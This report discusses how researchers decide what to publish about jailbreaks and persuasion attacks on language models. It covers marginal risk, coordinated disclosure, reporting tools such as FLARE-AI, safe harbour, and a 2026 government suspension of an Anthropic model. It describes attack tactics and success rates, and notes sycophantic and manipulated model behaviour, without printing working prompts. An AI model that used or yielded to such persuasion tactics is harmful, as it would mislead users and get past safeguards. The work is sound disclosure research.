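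Researchers who deceive human volunteers normally explain the deception afterwards. The *Pain Axis* researchers decided against this for models. They thought that a model can't meaningfully be debriefed, and that restarting a conversation to explain would expose a new instance to the same harmful text for an uncertain benefit. If an agent has lasting memory, there is a practical reason to correct the record even if the agent feels nothing. An agent whose notes still record the invented mistakes may apologise for them or delete good work when someone else uses it later.

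## How much of a working technique to publish

A message that makes a model more compliant is a research finding, but readers can also use it themselves, so researchers have to decide how much of it to publish. They can publish everything, describe the type of tactic and report its success rate without giving the wording, or share the result only with people who can act on it.

Many researchers recognise the risk without doing much about it. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 papers that introduced AI agents able to hack into computer systems on their own. Half of the papers released the program or printed its attack prompts, 7% withheld or restricted it for security reasons, and the rest didn't mention the matter. Although 57% acknowledged that others might misuse the work, only 15% described a concrete measure against it. USENIX Security, a leading conference,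 now expects authors to weigh the possible harms and explain their decision to go ahead. Only four of the 54 had weighed the harms and stated a decision.

### The case for full publication

The best argument for publishing a technique in full is that the results depend on exact wording. In the Wharton studies, compliance varied widely even between supposedly neutral prompts, and Meincke and colleagues warn that minor variations on their persuasive prompts might be less effective. Another team can't repeat such an experiment if it knows only that the prompt "used authority". Readers also need the wording to find flaws. Because Lehr and colleagues published both prompts from the Putin study, readers can see that GPT-4o received a brusque order in one condition and a politer offer of choice in the other.

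Supporters also argue that withholding the prompts keeps little from people who would misuse them. In their account of the 2026 study, Meincke and colleagues call the tactics "universally known" and say that using them takes no special expertise.

A third argument is that publicity leads to better safeguards. *Moral Combat* (2026) describes a new jailbreak and argues that publishing how it works motivates developers to improve their models. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) releases prompt templates so that defenders can study what gets past their filters. But researchers can give defenders the templates privately, and a published success rate may embarrass a company as much as the prompt would. Both reasons are weaker than the argument from replication.

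### The case for partial publication

Supporters of partial publication reply that only other researchers need the wording to replicate a result. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes a system in which the public gets the method, the scoring rules and prompts with the riskiest details removed. Reviewers and affected companies can receive the full transcripts in confidence.

They can also receive a cryptographic commitment, typically a short code computed from the restricted files. If anyone changes a file, the code no longer matches, so an auditor can confirm that everyone received the same data. The code can't show that the researchers recorded every conversation.

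*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) adds a scientific reason for restricting access. Developers can train a model on public test prompts, which raises its score without making it more resistant to other attacks. Publishing the prompts so that others can repeat the test can therefore make later results less reliable. Maple and colleagues publish their methods and combined results, withhold the prompts and code, and offer authorised auditors access. So far, that access has included a review of the attacks by one member of MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark. Such a review is less independent than a replication by outsiders.

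Researchers disagree about which models most need this protection. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) releases full attack transcripts for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but withholds the prompts that worked on commercial services. Maple and colleagues think the risk is especially serious for open-weight models, because no company can repair every copy. But people who have a copy can often retrain it to remove its refusals, so a working prompt may give them little. The prompt is more useful to people using a commercial service, who can't retrain the model this way. The company can block the prompt, however, so even a short delay before publication may help.

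Partial publication also requires someone to decide who may see the withheld prompts. AI safety researchers have no general licence, so authors often have to judge requests themselves. Replication then depends on one author, who may favour acquaintances or stop answering email.

### The case for withholding

Some people would withhold a result altogether because nobody can take it back once it is public. For the same reason, Maple and colleagues judged what to release by the worst harm it could realistically cause, not the most likely harm. For mass-casualty weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models tested. Even without any prompts, a misuser could use a table of success rates by model and subject to choose which product to try first.

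But people other than the developers may also be able to act on a result. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that individual models' results on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it. Maple and colleagues now plan to publish such results once they can give reliable margins of error. With an open-weight model, everyone who runs a copy may need to act.

Withholding the details also prevents outsiders from checking the result, and a company could leave the weakness unfixed without its customers knowing. Withholding is easiest to justify when the possible harm is severe and the details would be of little use to anyone except the developer and people who would misuse them.

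### What publication adds

Marginal risk is the risk that something adds to the risk that already exists. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much harm attackers could do with no significant help from AI, and then how much AI adds. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) similarly estimates the risk added by an AI assistant, considering how much time misuse would take and how many people would be willing to spend that long on it.

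The same reasoning applies to a paper:

marginal risk of publication = risk if the researchers print the wording − risk if they don't

In an invented example, a misuser knows a tactic, but only 1 wording in 50 works on a certain product, and that wording succeeds in 80% of attempts. The company suspends an account after five attempts. If the misuser tries a new wording each time, the chance of success before suspension is about 8% (1 − 0.984⁵). If the misuser has a wording already tested and found to work, the chance is over 99.9% (1 − 0.2⁵).

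In this case, printing the wording adds about 92 percentage points to the misuser's chance of getting an answer. It would add almost nothing if the same wording were already on a popular forum, or if the company had blocked it before publication. The harm would also be small if the answer contained only what the misuser could find in a library.

### Three decisions about what to print

The Wharton team (Meincke and colleagues) published example prompts on a public web page, with a control prompt and a persuasive one for each of the seven principles in the 2026 study. They named the substance requested but replaced most of the models' instructions with short summaries. They don't explain there why they printed the prompts, though their argument that the tactics are universally known would support doing so.

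The page is of limited use to someone who wants to misuse it. The success rates are averages over three models and six substances, so they don't show how well a prompt works on a particular model and substance. In the examples for liking and reciprocity, the model refuses even the persuasive prompt. But the researchers list all six substances and say which the models were most and least willing to help with. They could have explained the tactics just as well with a placeholder for the substance and given the full list to other researchers on request.

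On the page for the 2025 study, Meincke and colleagues printed only prompts asking for an insult, each with its success rate. They were less careful in the preprint, which also includes a drug prompt, its 95% success rate, and an outline the model gave in reply.

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) does not publish the exact prompts it used. The study had one language model attack three others (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) in 15 conversations, four of which ended in a jailbreak. Owiredu-Ashley argues that printing the successful prompts could help people misuse models without an equal benefit to research, and offers them to researchers on request. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify the models' three developers before publication, reasoning that the general strategies were already well known and the study had found no new technical flaw.

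These reasons are hard to reconcile. If the exact prompt would save a misuser some work, it could also save the developer some, because the developer could add it to the tests for its next model, and sending it would take very little effort. *AMT-X* (2026) makes a more useful distinction. It treated models' weakness to multi-turn attacks as already known, but reported specific flaws in live services privately and, before publication, confirmed that the providers had fixed them.

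Owiredu-Ashley also released the attacking model, which can write new prompts of the kind withheld. The model is not very reliable, as it sometimes refused to write an attack, and in longer trial conversations it drifted from its task and began thanking the other model for its insights. It also ran on expensive hardware. A casual misuser would probably gain less from it than from a published prompt, but a well-funded one could gain more. The withheld prompts haven't been shown to work reliably either, because Owiredu-Ashley ran only one conversation for each combination of request and model.

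In *Blind Compliance*, Ackles and Whitson (2026) reproduced much of the text of a widely shared jailbreak and compared it line by line with tactics that abusers use to control their partners. They say the text already circulates freely among jailbreakers but few outside researchers have studied it, so they expected their paper to help defenders more than misusers. They also say they could not have made their argument without the text.

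The claim that the jailbreak already circulates is convincing, since a forum where users discuss it has about 37,000 visitors a week. But the risk the paper adds comes from its commentary as well as the jailbreak's text, because explaining what each passage does could help someone write a better version. Ackles and Whitson considered whether linking jailbreaks to research on coercive control might make them more effective, and decided that the likely benefit outweighed that risk.

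Ackles and Whitson's claim that they needed the text is only partly convincing. Readers can't judge an interpretation of words they can't see, so a close reading requires quotation. But they removed the harmful examples and cut other passages for length without losing their argument. They might have managed with shorter quotations and given reviewers the rest. They also say where to find the full text, which makes the removals less effective.

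They chose the version its creator advertised as the most effective against Claude Opus models released before Opus 5.5, partly because it was also the most complete. An outdated version might have worked just as well for their purpose, because their argument is about the relationship the text sets up between user and model, not how often the text works.

### When the tactic is already well known

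Even when a tactic is well known, a little-known wording of it can work much better than others. Claims of authority, for example, raised compliance far more in one Wharton study than in the other. Someone who knows that such claims sometimes work doesn't know which sentence will work on which model. Publishing the success rate also helps people who want to misuse the prompt, because if it works 80% of the time, someone who gets a refusal knows to try again.

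Researchers have defended publication with opposite claims about how hard persuasion is. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024) argues that most people would find it difficult to write persuasive prompts in large numbers, so a list of tactics is unlikely to cause widespread misuse. The Wharton researchers say that the tactics need no special expertise. A tested prompt gives a misuser little unless persuasion is hard, in which case it supplies the skill they lack. The 2024 researchers evidently saw this danger, because they withheld the program they had trained to rewrite requests persuasively.

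The later Wharton study suggests that effective wording may become harder to find. The newer models sometimes detected a tactic, and Meincke and colleagues expect persuaders to adapt by making their appeals subtler. This is a reason to be more cautious about publishing tested prompts than descriptions of tactics. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) takes that approach, reporting average success rates but withholding the successful prompts. It also recommends restricting access to stored attack strategies because others could reuse them.

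*REPRO* (2026) releases the code of a program that writes attacks, partly because simpler methods are already widely available. That would be a good reason if the new program were no better than those methods, but researchers seldom publish a method that offers no improvement. The added risk of releasing the program comes from whatever it does better.

Tested prompts become less useful over time, because wording that works on one model may fail on the next. The 2025 prompts for GPT-4o mini are probably of little use now to anyone who wants to misuse them. Researchers who withhold a prompt can therefore set a date to reconsider publishing it.

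### Two prompts and four questions

Researchers deciding what to publish can ask how new the information is, how specific it is, how much harm it could do, and whether anyone can fix the problem. The table applies these questions to two prompts. None of the papers discussed here makes this comparison, and the answers are this report's own.

The insult prompt comes from the 2025 Wharton study. The hazardous prompt is hypothetical, and would get a current chatbot to give usable instructions for making a dangerous substance in 80% of attempts.

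| Question | Prompt that draws an insult | Prompt that draws hazardous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| How new? | Known tactic, new wording | Known tactic, new wording |
| How specific? | Exact text and its rate on one model | Exact text and its rate on one model |
| How harmful? | A user who asked for an insult receives one | Other people could be injured or killed |
| How fixable? | The developer can retrain the model but has little reason to hurry | The developer can block the prompt quickly, but not every rewording |

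The prompts differ only in how harmful they are and how urgently they need fixing, but those differences justify handling them differently. The researchers could print the insult prompt in full, because it would help other teams a great deal and misusers almost not at all. For the hazardous prompt, they could publish the type of tactic and its average success rate across several models, and share the exact text only with the developer and a few reviewers. Even after the developer blocks that prompt, the researchers should check that close rewordings also fail before printing it.

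A reader can keep the persuasive part of an insult prompt and replace the request. In the 2025 study, the authority prompts for the insult and the drug were almost identical apart from the request. The insult prompt succeeded 72% of the time and the drug prompt 95%. Researchers should therefore test whether a harmless prompt also works with dangerous requests, and treat it as hazardous if it does. By that standard, the authority prompt for the insult needed more care than its subject suggests, although the drug was a common medicine, which limited the possible harm. *REPRO* uses placeholders in most of its printed examples, but these have the same weakness because they hide the harmful goal and leave the structure of the attack visible.

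### Measuring the effect with a harmless request

Researchers could avoid many of these decisions by testing persuasion only on harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The 2025 Wharton study shows how well these might stand in for harmful requests, because it tested each principle on both an insult and a drug request. Persuasion raised average compliance by almost the same amount for both, from 28.1% to 67.4% for the insult and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the drug, according to Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation* (2025).

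The results for individual principles differed much more. The table shows the rise in percentage points, calculated from the rates Meincke and colleagues published.

| Principle | Insult | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 40.5 | 90.5 |
| Commitment | 81.2 | 99.3 |
| Liking | 21.3 | −0.3 |
| Reciprocity | 10.3 | 6.9 |
| Scarcity | 71.9 | 29.1 |
| Social proof | 5.4 | 16.5 |
| Unity | 44.4 | 24.6 |

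The two figures for each principle differ by 24 points on average, and the overall averages match largely because these differences cancel out. Commitment had the largest effect on both requests. But testing only the insult would have suggested that scarcity works much better than authority, when the opposite was true of the drug request. Some of the differences come from the control prompts, such as the liking control for the drug request, where compliance was already so high that it could barely rise. In this study, testing the insult was a good way to find out whether persuasion raised compliance at all, but not how much a particular tactic would help with the drug request.

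Testing only harmless requests can also miss safeguards that developers build for particular dangers. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues asked models to write persuasive messages on subjects ranging from cake to radicalisation and child sexual abuse. GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the extreme subjects, whereas Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. A test that asked only about cake would probably have missed this difference. The study didn't put the models under social pressure, so it shows that their willingness to comply depends on the subject, but not that the effect of trying to persuade them does.

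Rewording a dangerous request to make it safer can cause a similar problem. *AMT-X* phrased all requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as safety-evaluation queries, and neither generated nor stored instructions. This reduced the danger of the experiment, but a model may respond differently to someone who seems to be testing its safety than to someone who seems to want a weapon.

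Researchers could combine the two methods by running most of an experiment on harmless requests, publishing those prompts in full, and testing a few dangerous requests in private. They would choose harmless and dangerous requests with similar control rates, so that both had room to rise, and report how well the harmless results predicted the dangerous ones. If the predictions were good, later teams could use harmless requests alone to study questions such as whether reasoning protects a model from persuasion. Someone would still have to ask a particular product for dangerous instructions to find out whether it will give them.

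## Whom to tell first, and what protects the researcher

Researchers who keep a working prompt out of print still have to decide who should see it. Software security has a standard answer in coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, on an agreed timetable. It usually has four steps:

1. Report: the researcher privately sends the software's maker, the vendor, a description of the flaw and the steps that reproduce it.
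2. Confirm: the vendor repeats the steps and judges how serious the flaw is.
3. Fix: the vendor prepares a patch while the researcher keeps quiet for an agreed period, often a few months.
4. Publish: the vendor releases the patch, and either side can then describe the flaw.

When a flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator can pass on the report and arrange one publication date for all of them. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this since 1988 (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). Delaying publication gives vendors time to write a patch, and the prospect of publication gives them a reason to hurry. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which disclosure greatly sped up the release of patches.

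### Flaws without a patch

Susceptibility to persuasion causes problems from the second step onwards. Many software flaws either let an attacker in or don't, but Longpre and colleagues point out that language models have no such clear line. Persuasive prompts in the 2026 Wharton study succeeded about half the time, so a vendor that tried one once might well see a refusal. The vendor would need about 150 conversations with the persuasive prompt and 150 with the control to have an 80% chance of detecting that study's 16-point rise in compliance. A useful report therefore has to include the control prompt and the number of runs.

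The report should also give the date of the test. If the vendor can't reproduce the result, the researcher may have made a mistake, or the vendor may already have changed the model.

A complete fix may not exist. MLCommons states that developers can make jailbreaks rarer and less harmful but cannot prevent them entirely, and Anthropic thinks the same. A fix can also make a model reject valid corrections, as Llama did in Basta and colleagues' tests.

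Google has argued that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right about persuasion. A filter might soon learn to block one dangerous prompt and its close rewordings, but it could take much longer to train a model to ignore unsupported claims of authority while still using helpful information about the user.

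A fix for one model may not protect the next. The Wharton researchers found that persuasion worked on GPT-4o mini in 2025 and on GPT-5 mini, from the same company, in 2026. A new model can therefore have the same general weakness as an older one, so developers should rerun reported prompts before each release. The findings don't show that a repaired flaw returned, because the researchers used different prompts for the two models and nobody had tested a fix in between.

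The same study found the effect in models from three companies. Jailbreaks work through ordinary language, so they can apply to many systems at once, as Maple and colleagues note. A researcher may then need to tell several vendors, some of which will need more time than others. Waiting for the slowest leaves the public uninformed for longer, and every additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

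If researchers find that flattery slightly raises compliance, delaying publication by three months would probably achieve little, because no vendor could remove the weakness in that time. They could publish the general result at once and send the vendors their data. A delay is more useful for a specific dangerous prompt that vendors can block, but the researchers should agree on a date for publishing a general account. Otherwise a vendor could delay publication indefinitely by saying that the fix is incomplete.

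### One report for several developers

Longpre and others (2025) propose coordination centres for AI flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes how these would route reports. A researcher would write one report, and the centre would tag it and send it to the organisations that subscribe to those tags. Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", for example, and a government agency to a tag for cybersecurity impact.

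FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released in 2026, provides part of this system. Longpre and colleagues first compared twelve existing reporting systems, run by developers, security organisations and public databases of AI failures. Their forms had from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Recipients said they needed to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, but only two forms included this question.

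In FLARE-AI, the reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30. Developers had asked for the model's name and version, how the reporter accessed it (such as through a website or another company's product), and the reporter's location, which can affect which laws apply.

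The reporter can download the finished report and send it themselves, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators. FLARE-AI then delivers the report to the chosen recipients automatically, partly by email, in a format their software can read. It does not keep a central copy. It doesn't forward reports of child sexual abuse material, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Instead, it directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

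Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. In some sessions, security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They identified ambiguous terms and questions that lacked an "unknown" option, and the designers corrected both. This is good evidence that the form became easier to use, but not that more people will report flaws or that vendors will fix them sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave those questions to future work.

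FLARE-AI defines a flaw as any conditions that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of the system, which is broad enough to include susceptibility to persuasion. But delivering a report doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would also grade the severity of each jailbreak, set a deadline for fixing it, pay the researcher and publish statistics on how long each company takes. A clearinghouse would have more influence over companies than a reporting form, but it would also hold many unfixed jailbreaks in one place, making it an attractive target for thieves.

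### What the largest companies accept

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also describe the routes that companies offered in August 2026. Both are campaigning to change these policies, and Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers. They therefore know the system from experience but are not neutral. The table adds details from Longpre and colleagues.

| Company | Route | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
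| OpenAI | Reward programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all prompts and findings |
| OpenAI | Web form for harmful content | Intended for individual replies that break policy |
| Anthropic | Reward programme for the same kinds of weapons | Researchers must apply, and need consent to disclose even a jailbreak that Anthropic has fixed |
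| Anthropic | Programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open to anyone and without a non-disclosure agreement, but unpaid; researchers agree with Anthropic when to publish |
| Google | Reward programme for security flaws | Accepts three of four categories of prompt attack and sends content violations elsewhere |
| Google | Feedback buttons in its products | No acknowledgement and no place to explain the method |

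Most findings about social pressure fit none of the specialised programmes. Talking a chatbot out of a correct medical answer, or blaming an agent until it deletes its records, involves neither weapons nor hacking. The researcher may have to use a general feedback form or find an employee who works on the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have needed personal contacts, which most researchers don't have, to get attention for their own findings.

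Reporting through an official address doesn't guarantee an answer either. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, and received only an automated response. He and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging such reports because a written record could help people who later sue them. That is plausible, but an understaffed safety team would also explain the lack of a reply.

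A researcher who signs the agreement attached to a reward programme gets access to people who can fix the flaw, but may lose the right to publish. It is also unclear whether the agreement allows the researcher to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would have these agreements cover only full prompts and harmful outputs, and would let researchers publish a general account after a fix or a set period. They would also allow reports to governments and other affected developers. These terms would keep the dangerous details secret without hiding that a model was vulnerable.

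### Terms of service and safe harbour

Researchers who test refusals also take a legal risk. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, trying to get harmful output from a model breaches developers' usage policies, so a researcher who reports a success also admits to breaking them. The company could close the account, which would end the experiment and prevent the researcher from checking a fix. It might also sue for breach of contract. Studies of whether chatbots yield when told they are wrong should carry much less risk, because ordinary users often tell them the same thing.

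US copyright law gives researchers only limited protection. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office has made exemptions for some research on protected systems, but Longpre and colleagues describe these exemptions as limited. An exemption doesn't cancel a researcher's contract with an AI company or require the company to keep the researcher's account open.

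A safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its system in good faith and within set rules. Many software companies include this promise in their policies for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that AI companies often exclude jailbreaks from theirs, so the promise may not clearly cover someone who reports one. The 2025 proposal for coordination centres would extend safe harbour to people who test AI systems and follow agreed rules.

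For a persuasion experiment, the rules could require researchers to use their own accounts, avoid real people's private data and stop collecting dangerous answers once they have enough to measure the effect. A company that wanted to encourage such work could also promise not to suspend accounts automatically when its filters flag a registered study, since a researcher who followed every rule could otherwise lose access halfway through.

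Even a generous safe harbour has limits, because a company can waive only its own rights. It can't stop another company from suing, give anyone permission to possess illegal material, or consent on behalf of people whom an agent emails during a test. Researchers who test an agent that runs one company's model on another company's software may need permission from both.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

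In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign access to an AI model after learning of a jailbreak. The technique was not psychological, but the case shows what can happen when a report reaches a government within days.

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

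This order of events comes largely from unnamed sources, and other reports differ. Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative, since an unnamed source had told Politico that the government asked for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says at least five other companies called senior officials. Amazon said that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

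On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone that evening.

Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the government was acting because military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied on powers from a 2018 export law that one expert said the department had never used. Other experts doubted that the law applied, because customers use the models remotely and the company doesn't export a copy.

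Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the finding as isolated and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. An official said the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company got 90 minutes to comply and no details of the threat.

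Anthropic gave its own account that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could produce the same results. It also argued that if governments recalled models for flaws of this kind, no company could release a new one. Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter.

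The government allowed a limited group to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick explaining that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion "now presented" by the models. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests.

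Neither side's account settles how serious the finding was. Anthropic published more technical detail, but most of that detail came from its own tests. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's reaction seemed far out of proportion to what the report described. Her view is useful outside evidence, although Anthropic had shown her the report.

### Telling the vendor, the government or the public

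The case is a poor test of telling the vendor first. Jassy spoke with officials within about two days of the model's release, so Anthropic had little time to respond even if Amazon informed it immediately. In software security, a vendor might have months. There is therefore no way to know whether Anthropic would have fixed the problem without government pressure, though it might have waited because it considered the finding minor.

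The dispute does show why a vendor shouldn't be the only judge of severity. Anthropic has since proposed that companies score jailbreaks on four criteria, and is developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of harmful task it works on
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily an attacker could find it

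A persuasion technique could score high on the last three criteria, because the same tactic may work on many requests, needs no programming and is often common knowledge. The first criterion would separate a prompt that draws an insult from one that draws dangerous instructions. Under this system, a well-known technique is more urgent to fix, even though publishing it would add less risk. The criteria don't cover sycophancy well, because they measure what an attacker gains. When a chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief about a medicine, there is no attacker, and the user is harmed.

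Telling the government brought a much faster and more drastic response. Officials acted the day after Jassy's call, but their order removed the whole model from all its users, including people defending computer systems, for more than two weeks. People who make such reports can't control what follows. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models, yet the order applied only to Anthropic's. Going to a government first makes most sense when the danger is severe and immediate, or when the vendor has ignored a serious report.

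Few researchers can call the Treasury secretary, as Amazon did, but the incident may have helped them indirectly. Anthropic announced its open programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks on the day the controls ended, but kept the strict agreement for its programme on weapons-related jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that outside pressure explains the difference. The timing supports their inference, though Anthropic might also consider details about weapons more dangerous to publish.

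Amazon reported its finding privately, so the case provides little evidence about telling the public first. Publishing a working technique immediately would have warned users and put pressure on Anthropic, but it would also have given attackers the technique before the new filter existed. But because the report was kept private, most outsiders had to choose between two conflicting accounts without seeing the evidence. Moussouris could assess the finding because she had read the report. Researchers who discover a dangerous persuasion technique could give the full prompts to the vendor and an independent expert at the same time, and ask the expert to publish a judgement of its severity without revealing the wording.
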